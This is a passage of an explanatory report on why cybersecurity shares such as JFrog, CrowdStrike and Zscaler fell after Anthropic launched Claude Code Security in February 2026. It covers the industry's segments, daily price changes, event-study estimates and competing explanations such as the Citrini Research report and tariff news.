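# The fall in cybersecurity shares after the launch of Claude Code Security, February 2026

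## What cybersecurity companies sell and what Anthropic launched

On Friday 20 February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, announced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans source code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break in, steal data or take control. Shares of cybersecurity companies fell that day and again on Monday 23 February. CrowdStrike, one of the largest, closed almost 8% down on the Friday, according to SiliconANGLE's launch-day report, *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). Many of the other companies that fell do not sell code scanning.

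The products these companies sell differ most in when they act. Some check software before its release, when developers can still change it easily. Others provide runtime security, which detects and stops attacks on live systems as they happen. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divides the industry this way. The table shows the main segments and the listed companies whose main business is in or near each.

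| Segment | What it protects | When it acts | Listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application security | A company's own code and the components inside it | Mostly before release | GitLab |
| Software supply chain | Software packages on their way from developer to live system | Mostly before release | JFrog |
| Endpoint | Laptops, servers and other devices | Runtime | CrowdStrike, SentinelOne |
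| Network | Traffic between users, offices and websites | Runtime | Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Zscaler, Cloudflare |
| Identity | Logins and permissions | Runtime | Okta, SailPoint |
| Cloud | Rented servers and storage, and their settings | Mostly runtime | No specialist; CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell it too |

### Security before release

Application security means finding and fixing flaws in software. Its standard tool is static analysis (SAST), which checks source code without running it. According to SiliconANGLE, a traditional static analysis program compares every snippet of code with a database of rules, each describing a common kind of mistake. Rules work well for finding passwords left in the code or outdated encryption methods. The program misses flaws that no rule covers, for instance in a niche programming language. Rules also match some harmless code, which produces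 false positives, or reported vulnerabilities that turn out not to be real.

Most programs also contain a lot of code taken from elsewhere, much of it free and open-source. Software composition analysis (SCA) lists these third-party components and checks each one against records of known vulnerabilities. If version 2.3 of a component has a reported flaw, the tool recommends a later version. Dynamic testing runs the program and attacks it from outside.

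The specialists usually sell these tools together. A Veracode (2026) press release lists static analysis, dynamic analysis, SCA and penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in, among the company's products. Many vendors compete in this field, and the research firm Gartner assessed 18 of them for its 2026 comparison of application security testing, according to Checkmarx (2026), one of the 18. The vendors no longer rely on rules alone. In July 2026, for example, Checkmarx launched a scanner that combines its rules with AI models.

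GitLab does the same work with scanners built into the platform it sells, where developers store, test and release their code. Programmers call the automatic steps between a developer's change and the live product a pipeline. Many established security companies offer tools that stop an update in the pipeline when it contains vulnerable code.

JFrog works at a slightly later stage, with the finished packages built from source code. Companies use its platform to store these packages and control which ones go into their products. On its February 2026 results call, JFrog said its security products protect packages, compiled programs and AI models "even before software enters the organization." JFrog (2026) put its core security products at only 7% of 2025 revenue, or about $37 million of $531.8 million. Its shares lost nearly a quarter of their value on launch day.

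### Runtime security

Endpoint security protects devices. CrowdStrike's customers install a small program, called a sensor, on each laptop and server. It records what happens on the machine and blocks activity that resembles an attack. The industry calls this endpoint detection and response (EDR). Older antivirus software checks files against a list of known malicious programs, so a slight change to a program can defeat it. EDR also looks at behaviour, which matters because many intruders use no malicious program. CrowdStrike's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for the year to January 2026, says that 82% of its detections in 2025 were malware-free attacks, in which intruders worked by hand with stolen passwords and the victim's own tools. SentinelOne sells a competing product.

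Network security companies inspect traffic. Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet built their businesses on firewalls, which control what traffic can enter or leave a company's network. Zscaler does a similar job from its own data centres, through which customers route their employees' connections. Cloudflare filters out malicious requests before they reach its customers' websites.

Identity security controls who can log in and what they can access. Okta runs the login. SailPoint tracks which employees have access to which systems, so that a person who moves from payroll to sales does not keep access to the payroll system. The best-known cloud security specialists are Wiz and Orca Security, neither of which had listed shares of its own in February 2026. Their products look for dangerous settings in rented computing, such as a storage folder that anyone on the internet can open.

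These segments overlap. CrowdStrike offers 33 modules, including identity protection, cloud security and a product that helps developers deal with vulnerabilities before deployment. Palo Alto Networks completed its $25 billion purchase of the identity company CyberArk on 11 February, nine days before the launch (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). After the deal, its executives said, the company had a product in nearly every major category of security, the trade magazine CRN reported in *Palo Alto Networks Completes $25B Acquisition Of CyberArk For Identity Security Push*. The table therefore lists each company by its main business and leaves out a good part of what it sells.

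### One flaw, from the code to a live attack

Suppose a company runs a website where customers look up their invoices, and the web address of invoice 1041 ends in 1041. The code checks whether the visitor has logged in and then fetches the invoice with that number, but the developer forgot to check whether the invoice belongs to that visitor. Any customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address can read somebody else's invoice. Specialists call this kind of flaw broken access control.

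Application security tools could catch the mistake first, while the code is still with the developer. A rule-based scanner will probably miss it, because each line is correct on its own and the mistake is a missing line. Whether that line is needed depends on what the website is for, and no general database of rules contains that information. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), lists broken access control among the flaws that rule-based tools often miss. Anthropic built Claude Code Security for this development stage, and its model traces how data moves through the whole application. In principle, it could find that the code for delivery addresses checks ownership and the code for invoices does not. SCA would not help here because the company wrote the code itself. It would be the right tool if the same mistake were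 in a third-party component and somebody had already reported it.

The change then enters the pipeline, which will not stop it if no scanner has flagged it. Supply chain tools that check packages for known problems will also pass it. Dynamic testing could still expose the flaw before release if the tester sets up two customer accounts and uses one to request the other's invoice.

Once the website is live, an attacker opens an ordinary account and runs a script that requests every invoice number in turn. The login service correctly confirms the attacker's identity, because the account is genuine, but the application chooses which invoice to show. A filter in front of the website receives well-formed requests that contain no malicious commands. It may block the script for sending too many requests, though the attacker can slow down. EDR on the server also has little to detect, because the server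 is sending out invoices as it normally does.

Things change if the attacker wants more than invoices. Say that an administrators' page for uploading files lacks an access check as well, and the attacker uses it to place a program on the server. The attack can then take the course that CrowdStrike gives as typical: a foothold on one machine, then stolen credentials, then a spread to other machines, and at the end encryption, destruction or theft of data. Runtime security gets several chances along the way:

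- EDR can flag a web server that suddenly starts to run unfamiliar commands, and cut it off from the rest of the network.
- Identity tools can demand a second proof of identity when an administrator's password turns up on a strange machine. Tight permissions limit what that password opens.
- Cloud security software may have warned weeks before that the server could reach storage it had no need of.
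- A firewall can block a large transfer to an unknown address.

These products can contain the damage, but a developer still has to add the missing check. A tool that reads source code, in turn, cannot observe system settings, login processes or the behaviour of users, which often cause security failures, as CSIS points out. An attacker who tricks an employee into giving up a password, for example, does not need a flaw in the code.

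### The launch

On 20 February, Anthropic released the tool as a limited research preview, an early version for a restricted group of users who help improve it. The tool formed part of the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Organisations on Claude's Enterprise and Team plans could apply for access. Anthropic also invited maintainers of open-source projects, whose code is freely available, to apply for free and faster access. The tool shows each finding with a severity rating and a suggested patch, and a person must approve any change to the code.

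OpenAI had introduced Aardvark, which had many of the same capabilities as Claude Code Security, about four months earlier.

Hundreds of organisations tried the tool during the preview, which lasted about two months. Anthropic then opened it to all Enterprise customers as a public beta, as CRN's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security* reported, while customers on the Team plan had to wait. By then, Anthropic had shortened the product's name to Claude Security, according to the technology news site Techzine.

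### What investors could sell

CSIS names Snyk, Checkmarx, Veracode and Black Duck as examples of companies whose core business is application security. None of the four is listed on a stock exchange.

Private equity firms, which buy companies with money from large investors, control or back three of the four. Hellman & Friedman, joined by TPG, completed its purchase of Checkmarx in April 2020 (Checkmarx, 2020), and the deal database Mergr's *Checkmarx Overview* lists both as owners along with K1 Investment Management. TA Associates agreed in 2022 to invest in Veracode at a valuation of $2.5 billion, and the previous majority owner, Thoma Bravo, kept a minority stake, according to Veracode. Black Duck was a division of Synopsys, a listed company, until October 2024, when Clearlake and Francisco Partners bought it for up to $2.1 billion (Clearlake, 2024). A December 2026 release from Black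 Duck (2026) still names Clearlake as the company's backer.

Snyk has raised its money from private investors, including Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as one of the main ones, according to *Snyk to lay off 90 employees* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, gives Snyk's most recent valuation as $7.4 billion and found no definite plans for a stock market listing as of June 2026.

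So an investor who read the announcement on 20 February and wanted to bet against code scanning had no pure code-scanning specialist among these four to sell. Shares in JFrog and GitLab were available, but both companies sell scanning as one part of a much larger platform.

Most of the listed companies depend on subscriptions, which customers buy for a fixed term and then renew or drop. In the quarter to 31 January 2026, subscriptions brought in $1.24 billion of CrowdStrike's $1.31 billion revenue. Companies report the yearly value of their current subscriptions as annual recurring revenue (ARR). JFrog, for example, calculates ARR for monthly subscribers by multiplying what they will pay in a given month by 12. Share prices depend on renewals that are still years away, so worry about AI can lower them long before there is any effect on sales.

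Investors can also buy or sell shares across the whole industry through an exchange-traded fund, a basket of shares that trades on a stock exchange like a single share. Two such funds are Global X Cybersecurity (ticker symbol BUG) and First Trust Nasdaq Cybersecurity (CIBR). Selling either fund means selling a stake in companies from several segments in one trade, whether or not those companies scan code.

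## Which shares fell, and by how much

Anthropic announced Claude Code Security at 1 p.m. New York time on Friday 20 February, three hours before the stock market closed. Cybersecurity shares began to fall within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). By the close, JFrog had lost a quarter of its value and most of the sector's best-known companies had lost between 4% and 10%, though Palo Alto Networks had lost only 1.5%. The selling continued on Monday 23 February, when CrowdStrike and Zscaler fell more than they had on Friday.

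The table gives each share's change on Friday and on Monday, and its total fall from the close on Thursday 19 February to the close on Monday. Rounded figures are less certain than those with two decimals. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

| Company | Segment | Friday | Monday | Two-day fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Software supply chain | −24.94% | −5.5% | 29% |
| CrowdStrike | Endpoint | about −8% | −9.85% | 17% |
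| SailPoint | Identity | −9.4% | −7.6% | 16% |
| Cloudflare | Network | −8.1% | about −9% | about 16% |
| Zscaler | Network | −5.47% | −10.31% | 15% |
| Okta | Identity | −9.18% | about −6% | about 15% |
| SentinelOne | Endpoint | −4.35% | −4% to −5% | 8% to 9% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network | −1.52% | −3.07% | 4.5% |
| GitLab | Application security | over −8% | – | – |
| Varonis | Protection of stored data | −7.68% | – | – |
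| Tenable | Checks of live systems for known vulnerabilities | – | about −12% | – |
| Netskope | Network | – | about −12% | – |
| Datadog | Monitoring of live systems | – | about −11% | – |
| Fortinet | Network | – | −4% to −6% | – |

Closing prices are the best evidence. Fund Library's *Palo Alto Networks Inc* (2026) has the complete daily series for that company, and YCharts' *JFrog Ltd. (FROG)* (2026) has JFrog's close on launch day. Monday's closes for CrowdStrike and Zscaler come from Marketlog's *CrowdStrike Holdings Inc. (CRWD)* (2026) and *Zscaler Inc. (ZS)* (2026).

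The other Friday figures come from the press. CTech's *Cyber stocks plunge, but Anthropic’s security tool isn’t a killer app* gives the figures for Cloudflare and SailPoint, Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic releases Claude security tool, cybersecurity stocks plummet* (2026) gives Okta's, a market report on Webull gives Zscaler's, and Globes' *JFrog tumbles 25% after launch of Claude Code Security* (2026) gives SentinelOne's and Varonis's.

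The news site Circlo gave Monday's closing falls for JFrog and SailPoint. Its figures for CrowdStrike and Zscaler match the closing prices to two decimal places, which is some evidence that its JFrog and SailPoint figures are also right, but it wrongly gave Palo Alto's fall as 2.5%. The remaining Monday figures could be off by a percentage point or two, because reporters seem to have taken them while the market was still open.

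### How two falls combine

Simply adding the two daily percentages overstates the loss, because Monday's percentage applies to a price that Friday had already reduced. CrowdStrike closed at $388.60 on Friday. A fall of about 8% means that Thursday's close was roughly $422, so 92% of the value was left when Monday began. Monday's fall of 9.85% then left 90.15% of that:

0.92 × 0.9015 ≈ 0.83

CrowdStrike therefore kept 83% of its Thursday value and lost about 17%. Adding the two daily falls would give nearly 18%. The gap is wider when one of the falls is large. JFrog kept 0.7506 × 0.945, or about 71%, of its value. It fell 29% over the two days, while addition would give more than 30%.

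Palo Alto Networks shares fell 4.5%, from $150.99 at Thursday's close to $144.14 at Monday's.

### Tuesday's partial recovery

The selling eased on Tuesday 24 February, but only some of the shares recovered. Zscaler fell to $142, its lowest price in a year, before closing at $149.36, up 4.24% on the day. It regained about $6 of the nearly $26 a share it had lost since Thursday.

CrowdStrike rose as high as $360.90 during the day but closed at $350.25, eight cents below Monday's close, according to Marketlog. About 7 million of its shares changed hands, down from 15 million on Monday. Palo Alto Networks fell 1.71%, its sixth daily loss in a row, and closed 6.2% below its Thursday close.

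SecurityWeek's *Claude’s New AI Vulnerability Scanner Sends Cybersecurity Shares Plunging* also reports mixed results for the sector, with some companies' shares partly recovering and others trading lower. Software shares in general did better. The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF, a large fund that holds them, was up 2.4% during the session, according to the market data site Finviz.

After Tuesday's close, Benzinga reported that CrowdStrike had fallen nearly 17% since the announcement, Okta 13%, Zscaler 11% and SentinelOne 6%. The Okta and SentinelOne figures are smaller than the two-day falls in the table, so both shares probably regained a little on Tuesday. This is weak evidence, however, because Benzinga also reported an 8.6% fall for Palo Alto Networks, whose closing prices give a fall of 6.2%.

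### The funds

BUG, the Global X fund, fell 4.9% on launch day to its lowest close since November 2023. It fell close to a three-year low on Monday, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026). On Tuesday it closed at $24.37, less than 2% above its lowest price of the previous twelve months. Tuesday's close is calculated from Wednesday's close and daily change, as listed in The Motley Fool's *Global X Funds* (2026).

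A competing fund, the iShares Cybersecurity and Tech ETF, fell about 5% on Monday. First Trust's fund, CIBR, fell to its lowest level since late April 2025. According to Benzinga, CIBR had fallen for seven weeks in a row, its longest losing streak since 2015, so most of the streak came before Anthropic's announcement.

European cybersecurity funds fell less. Trackinsight's *Anthropic Claude security tool pressures cybersecurity ETFs* (2026) reported after the launch that they had lost 3.58% as a group over a week. Investors had withdrawn about $118 million from them since the start of the year, a small sum compared with the $4.87 billion the funds held.

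### Why published figures disagree

Sources give different figures for the same share's fall on the same day, mostly because they use different starting prices or prices taken at different times of day.

The research firm Forrester, for example, measured launch-day falls from the opening price, while news reports usually measure from the previous day's close. The next table compares the prices in Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* with figures measured from the previous close.

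| Company | Friday's open | Friday's close | Change from Friday's open | Change from Thursday's close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | $50.07 | $37.75 | −24.61% | −24.94% |
| GitLab | $28.91 | $26.39 | −8.72% | over −8% |
| Okta | $81.05 | $74.29 | −8.34% | −9.18% |
| CrowdStrike | $419.28 | $388.60 | −7.32% | about −8% |
| Cloudflare | $190.61 | $177.14 | −7.07% | −8.1% |
| Zscaler | $167.00 | $159.75 | −4.34% | −5.47% |
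| Palo Alto Networks | $150.36 | $148.70 | −1.10% | −1.52% |

On Friday, JFrog fell $12.54, or 24.9%, from Thursday's close of $50.29. Measured from Friday's opening price of $50.07, it fell $12.32, or 24.6%.

The choice of starting price matters more for the smaller falls. Zscaler's Thursday close works out at about $169, and the stock had already lost $2 when trading opened on Friday, more than three hours before the announcement. That was over a fifth of its launch-day fall. Palo Alto Networks had lost 63 cents by the open, more than a quarter of its $2.29 fall. Forrester's method leaves out these early losses, which the launch cannot have caused, but it still includes a morning of trading before the news.

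Reports of Monday's falls differ mostly because they used prices from different times of day. Reuters reporter Singh, in *CrowdStrike, Datadog and other cybersecurity stocks slide after Anthropic's AI tool launch*, reported that CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler were down around 11%. CrowdStrike's lowest price of the day, $342.72, was 11.8% below Friday's close, but it recovered some of the loss before the market closed. CSIS later repeated the 11% as the fall for the day. Datadog's figure in the first table comes from the same Reuters report, so its closing fall may have been smaller.

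Other reports used prices from times when the falls were smaller. Digital Today, a Korean news site, cited CNBC figures showing falls of nearly 10% for Netskope, 7% for Cloudflare and 6% for SailPoint. B2B News reported falls of 12%, over 9% and 9% for the same three companies. At least some of the B2B News figures are also not closing changes. It reported a fall of nearly 10% for Zscaler, which closed down 10.31%, and 9% for SailPoint, which closed down 7.6% according to Circlo.

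Even JFrog's 24.6% fall could have been calculated in two ways. *Why JFrog (FROG) Stock Is Falling Today* (Strnad, 2026), time-stamped eleven minutes after the close, gave that figure for the afternoon session. It may be the fall from the open, as in Forrester's table, or the fall from Thursday's close to a price of about $37.92 late in the day.

Reports of BUG's launch-day fall are harder to reconcile. *Anthropic launch of Claude Code Security triggers cybersecurity stock drop* gives 1.9%, alongside correct closing prices for JFrog and GitLab. CTech and Wallstreetcn both give 4.9%, and the report on Webull gives nearly 5%. These three may all come from one original report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, 4.9% fits much better with the losses of between 5% and 9% at so many of the large cybersecurity companies that day. The lower figure could be from early in the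 afternoon, or it could be a typing error.

Some reports, such as Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*, give changes for the whole week that ended on launch day. That report lists Palo Alto Networks among the worst performers, with a loss of more than 10%. The price record confirms the loss, from $166.95 on Friday 13 February to $148.70 a week later. But $11.15 of that $18.25 loss came on Wednesday 18 February, after the company's quarterly results and two days before Anthropic's announcement.

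In October, Google Finance's *Crowdstrike Holdings Inc* listed CrowdStrike's 52-week low as $85.68, exactly a quarter of the $342.72 the shares touched on 23 February. The number of shares had also roughly quadrupled, so the company had evidently split each share into four. Price databases adjust old prices after a split. The adjustment doesn't change percentage falls, but an unadjusted February price in dollars can't be used in the same calculation as an adjusted one.

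### Market value lost

Equibles' *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc* (2026) lists 253.6 million CrowdStrike shares. The two-day fall of about $72 a share therefore reduced the company's market value by some $18 billion, slightly more of it on Monday than on Friday.

The reported loss of about $20 billion in CrowdStrike's market value is a little high based on closing prices. The loss since Thursday reached about $20 billion at Monday's low of $342.72, so the figure may come from the middle of that session. Marketlog's market value for CrowdStrike, $104.44 billion, can't be used to check the loss, because it is identical on Monday and Tuesday and implies a share price of about $412, far above any price the shares traded at on either day. Monday's closing price implies a market value of about $89 billion.

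JFrog is a much smaller company. YCharts valued it at $4.5 billion after Friday's close, so it had lost about $1.5 billion in market value that day. Globes reported a loss of almost $3 billion, but measured it from the start of 2026, and JFrog's shares had already fallen 19.5% that year before launch day.

Palo Alto Networks lost more market value than JFrog on Friday, although its shares fell by a smaller percentage. It has 816 million shares, and each fell $2.29, for a total loss of nearly $1.9 billion. By Monday's close the loss had grown to $5.6 billion.

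### The segments compared

JFrog, whose products check software before release, fell more than twice as far on Friday as any other company in the table, for reasons that analysts disputed. Its fall loosely fits the pattern expected if investors had sold only the companies whose products Claude Code Security might replace. Losses would then have been concentrated in application security and smaller elsewhere.

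GitLab fell only a little over 8%, even though its built-in code scanners make it the closest match to Anthropic's tool among the listed companies. Cloudflare fell by about as much. The identity companies Okta and SailPoint each fell more than 9%, though neither sells code scanning as its main product.

On Monday the falls were even less concentrated among companies that secure code. JFrog's 5.5% fall was one of the smaller ones that day, and CrowdStrike and Zscaler, which both sell runtime security, each lost close to twice as much. Tenable and Netskope had the largest reported falls, at about 12%. Tenable looks for vulnerabilities, but in systems that are already running. Netskope controls employees' traffic to the internet and to cloud services. Datadog mainly sells software that engineers use to monitor the performance of their systems, and security is a side business for it.

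Shares in companies that sell similar products also fell by very different amounts. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne compete directly in endpoint security, yet CrowdStrike's two-day fall was about twice SentinelOne's. Among the network companies, Zscaler lost 15% and Palo Alto Networks 4.5%. These gaps are as wide as most of the gaps between segments, so a company's segment was a poor guide to how far its shares fell. Only the identity segment looks uniform, with both companies down about 15% or 16%, but two companies are too few to conclude much from.

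Palo Alto Networks was also unusual because its shares fell less than the others. It sells something in nearly every segment, so a general retreat from cybersecurity should have hit it about as hard. Perhaps many nervous shareholders had already sold on the Wednesday before the launch, when the shares dropped 6.82%. The shares fell less than that over the two days after the launch.

Forrester called the declines in identity, runtime detection and network security "sentiment contagion", meaning that fear about one kind of company had spread to others. It said the real damage was to tools that match code against known patterns. Most of the specialists in those tools had no listed shares, so most of the recorded losses fell on companies whose declines Forrester attributed to contagion. CrowdStrike alone lost about ten times as much market value over the two days as JFrog did.

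## Whether the launch caused the fall

Cybersecurity shares had been falling for weeks before 20 February, and other news moved the market on both days of the fall. The launch probably explains most of Friday's losses, but it explains less of Monday's, when investors sold almost every kind of software share.

### Measuring the effect of one piece of news

Economists use event studies to separate one piece of news from everything else that moves a share. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, and from that what it would probably have done on the day without the news. The gap between this estimate and the actual change is the abnormal return (AR). Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, uses the standard formulas:

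AR = R − (α + βRm)

CAR = the sum of the daily ARs over the window

R is the share's return on a given day, and Rm is the return of the market or some other benchmark. β measures how much the share usually moves when the benchmark moves 1%, and α is the share's average daily change when the benchmark doesn't change. The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) covers several days.

Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period. Gong used the period from 120 to 20 trading days before each event. For launch day, that would run from late August 2025 to 22 January 2026, so the steep falls of early February would not distort the estimates.

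CrowdStrike's launch day makes a simple example. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 47.62 points to 6,909.51, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/20/2026* (2026), a gain of 0.69%. MarketBeat gave CrowdStrike's β as 1.03 in early February. If α is zero, the share should have risen about 0.7%. It fell 8.0%, so:

AR = −8.0% − (0 + 1.03 × 0.69%) ≈ −8.7%

The abnormal return is larger than the fall because the market rose that day. The market moved so little that the choice of β hardly affects the result, and even a β of 2 would give −9.4%. StockStory's *Why CrowdStrike (CRWD) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026) reports a 7.9% fall, based on a closing price 27 cents higher than the one used here, which would change the result by about a tenth of a percentage point.

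Zacks Equity Research's *CrowdStrike Holdings (CRWD) Dips More Than Broader Market* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.04% on Monday and CrowdStrike fell 9.85%. The same formula gives an abnormal return of −8.8% for that day and a CAR of −17.5% for the two days. The CAR slightly overstates the loss because it adds daily percentages instead of compounding them.

CrowdStrike's share price often moves a lot, so the fall should also be compared with its normal range. V-Lab's *Crowdstrike Holdings Inc Asy. Power MEM Volatility Analysis* (2026), from New York University, forecast a volatility of 54.97% for the day before the launch. If this is an annual rate, it equals about 3.5% a day (54.97% divided by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year). Friday's abnormal return was 2.5 times as large. That is unusual, but CrowdStrike had a day almost as bad two weeks earlier.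 Dow Jones Newswires' *CrowdStrike Holdings Inc. Cl A Stock Sheds 9.2%, Underperforms Market* (2026) reports that the stock fell 9.2% on 5 February while the S&P 500 fell 1.2%, so its abnormal return was about −8.0%.

The calculation shows that something beyond the general market pushed CrowdStrike's shares down on launch day, but not what it was. The timing and the day's other news are better evidence of the cause.

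### Friday afternoon

The timing is the strongest reason to blame the launch. Cybersecurity shares began to fall within minutes of the 1 p.m. announcement, while the wider market rose. The S&P 500 was up 0.1% around midday, according to Fortune (2026), and finished the day up 0.7%, so a general market decline does not explain the fall.

The selling also built up over the afternoon. Slashdot's *Cyber Stocks Slide As Anthropic Unveils 'Claude Code Security'* quotes a Bloomberg report written during the session, when CrowdStrike had been down as much as 6.5%, SailPoint was down 6.8% and Okta 5.7%. All three closed even lower, with Okta down more than 9%, as one would expect if investors were still learning about the product.

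The claim about minutes rests only on a Benzinga article published four days later. CrowdStrike opened less than 1% below Thursday's close, so nearly all of its loss came during the trading day, but the opening price doesn't show how much of it came before 1 p.m. A minute-by-minute price chart for the day would show this.

The day's other big news is a poor explanation for the fall. Briefing.com's *Stocks weather macro crosscurrents to finish the week higher* (2026) describes a weak report on economic growth and slightly high inflation figures, both released before the market opened. Shortly after the opening, the Supreme Court struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, and Trump responded with plans for a new global tariff of 10%. This news affects the whole economy and gives no reason to sell Okta or SailPoint in particular, on a day when nine of the eleven sectors of the S&P 500 rose.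 CrowdStrike had no major company news either, since its quarterly results were not due until 3 March.

The iShares software fund (ticker symbol IGV) closed down 1.3% on Friday, while the cybersecurity fund BUG fell 4.9%, almost four times as much. A general fall in software shares can therefore explain only a small part of the cybersecurity losses. The true part may be even smaller, because IGV holds large cybersecurity companies such as CrowdStrike, whose falls pulled the fund down.

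### The sell-off already under way

On the day Claude Code Security launched, SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic had triggered a sell-off in business software shares earlier in February by launching plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. The plug-ins adapt the assistant to particular kinds of job, and investors worried that customers would need fewer specialised programs.

CrowdStrike's decline began earlier than that. On 5 February its shares fell for the seventh trading day in a row, a streak that began on 28 January. They had reached their highest price in a year, $566.90, on 12 November. By the eve of the launch they had fallen roughly $145 to about $422, twice what they lost over the next two trading days. The Bloomberg figures imply that BUG had also fallen before launch day, by about 11% since the start of the year.

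The selling also extended beyond software. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February as investors sold companies they thought AI might harm, and that the advertising technology company AppLovin lost nearly a fifth of its value. Five days later the bank Truist cut its price target for CrowdStrike from $600 to $550. Its analyst left the forecasts for revenue and operating income unchanged and said the share's weakness had nothing to do with the business itself, according to *CrowdStrike Stock Is Falling* (Mitkov, 2026). *CrowdStrike Holdings (CRWD) Stock Drops Despite Market Gains* (Zacks Equity Research, 2026) shows that CrowdStrike fell 3.57% that day while the S&P 500 rose slightly.

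This history helps to explain why security shares fell so far, though not why they fell on that afternoon. Investors had spent three weeks looking for companies that AI might hurt, and Anthropic had now named a new product after the security business. High valuations may also have made the shares more sensitive.

CrowdStrike had also recovered part of its earlier losses by then. It closed at $377.16 on 5 February and at $388.60 on launch day, so even after the launch its shares were 3% higher than two weeks before. They did not fall to a new low for the month until Monday.

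Palo Alto Networks' quarterly results probably explain very little of the other companies' losses on launch day. The results had sent Palo Alto's own shares down sharply on Wednesday 18 February, and weak results at one large vendor can make investors doubt the whole industry. But CrowdStrike's shares rose about 2% between Tuesday's close of $414.29 and Thursday's close, while investors were absorbing Palo Alto's news.

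### Monday's other news

Monday is much harder to interpret. The whole market fell, and several of the reasons had to do with AI.

A report from Citrini Research, an investment research firm, described a scenario in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, disrupt business models in many industries, starting with companies that sell software by subscription. It also raised the possibility of 10% unemployment, according to *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (Horner, 2026). *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), written around midday, said the report was reportedly the "proximate cause" of the day's selling. The S&P 500 had opened almost flat and risen briefly before fears about AI took hold. Most cybersecurity companies sell software by subscription, so the scenario gave investors a reason to sell their shares whether or not they had heard of Claude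 Code Security.

That day, Anthropic also promoted Claude's ability to modernise programs written in COBOL, a decades-old programming language that many banks and insurers still use for their core systems. Shares in IBM, which earns money from the computers and services that keep those systems running, then fell 13.13%, their steepest daily fall since 2000 according to a Reuters headline that Gong cites. The COBOL news was unrelated to security, but it showed investors a second established business that Anthropic might enter, one trading day after the first.

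Tariffs also worried investors. Trump raised the planned global rate from 10% to 15%, and shares in retailers that import many of their goods fell sharply. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) attributes the market's fall to both the tariffs and fears about AI.

The list of losers is long and varied. Briefing.com's *AI-disruption fears send major averages lower* (2026) reports these falls:

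- Datadog fell 11.28%, more than CrowdStrike.
- The private equity firm KKR fell 8.89%, because such firms own many software companies.
- Capital One fell 8.84% and American Express 7.20%, on fears that AI would reduce spending by people with high incomes.
- C.H. Robinson, which arranges freight transport, fell 6.77%.

Companies with no connection to code security, such as American Express, lost 7% or 9% that day, so similar losses at security companies are weak evidence that the launch caused them.

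Subtracting the software fund's change from each company's gives a rough idea of how much of the fall was specific to security companies. The fund, IGV, fell 1.3% on Friday and 4.7% on Monday. The next table shows the results of this subtraction, which amounts to an event study with IGV as the benchmark, α set to zero and β set to 1.

| Company | Friday, relative to IGV | Monday, relative to IGV |
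|---|---|---|
| JFrog | −23.6 points | −0.8 points |
| SailPoint | −8.1 | −2.9 |
| Okta | −7.9 | about −1 |
| Cloudflare | −6.8 | about −4 |
| CrowdStrike | −6.7 | −5.2 |
| Zscaler | −4.2 | −5.6 |
| Palo Alto Networks | −0.2 | +1.6 |

The median of the seven companies trailed the software fund IGV by 6.8 percentage points on Friday and by 2.9 on Monday, when Palo Alto Networks did better than IGV. The gap also narrowed for cybersecurity funds. BUG trailed IGV by 3.6 points on Friday, and on Monday the iShares cybersecurity fund fell about 5%, barely more than IGV.

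The most useful figures are JFrog's. Its shares fell the most on Friday, but only about as much as the average software share on Monday. If worry about code scanning had still been the main reason for selling, JFrog would probably have fallen more than most again, unless investors thought Friday's fall had already gone far enough.

CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell about twice as much as the software fund on Monday. A delayed reaction to the launch is plausible, because investors had only three hours of trading after it on Friday and many fund managers and analysts would have read up on the product over the weekend. Alternatively, these two shares may react more strongly than most software shares to bad news about AI. With a β of 2 against IGV, CrowdStrike's abnormal return would be −5.4% on Friday and about −0.5% on Monday. The case for a separate security effect on Monday therefore depends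 heavily on the assumed β, which hardly affects the case for Friday.

### The launches of October 2025

OpenAI introduced a similar tool, Aardvark, in October 2025. Google introduced CodeMender, an AI agent that finds and repairs vulnerable code, the same month. According to SiliconANGLE, Aardvark also tests vulnerabilities in an isolated environment to estimate how hard they would be to exploit.

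If the arrival of AI code scanning was enough to sink security shares, they should have fallen after the two launches in October. CrowdStrike instead reached its highest price in a year on 12 November. This doesn't rule out a dip on the launch days, and one company's peak is weak evidence about JFrog or Okta. But the October launches did no lasting damage to the share price of CrowdStrike, which lost the most market value in February.

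Two compatible explanations fit this contrast. Investors may have thought Anthropic's product was better, or that Anthropic was more likely to win business customers. Or the timing may have mattered more than the product, with a similar tool causing a panic in February because investors had already started to fear for software companies. In both explanations the launch set off Friday's fall, but in the second, much of the damage came from existing fears, and another announcement might have had a similar effect.

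### Two studies of AI announcements

Two papers from 2026 apply event studies to AI news. Neither measures the effect of Claude Code Security on cybersecurity companies.

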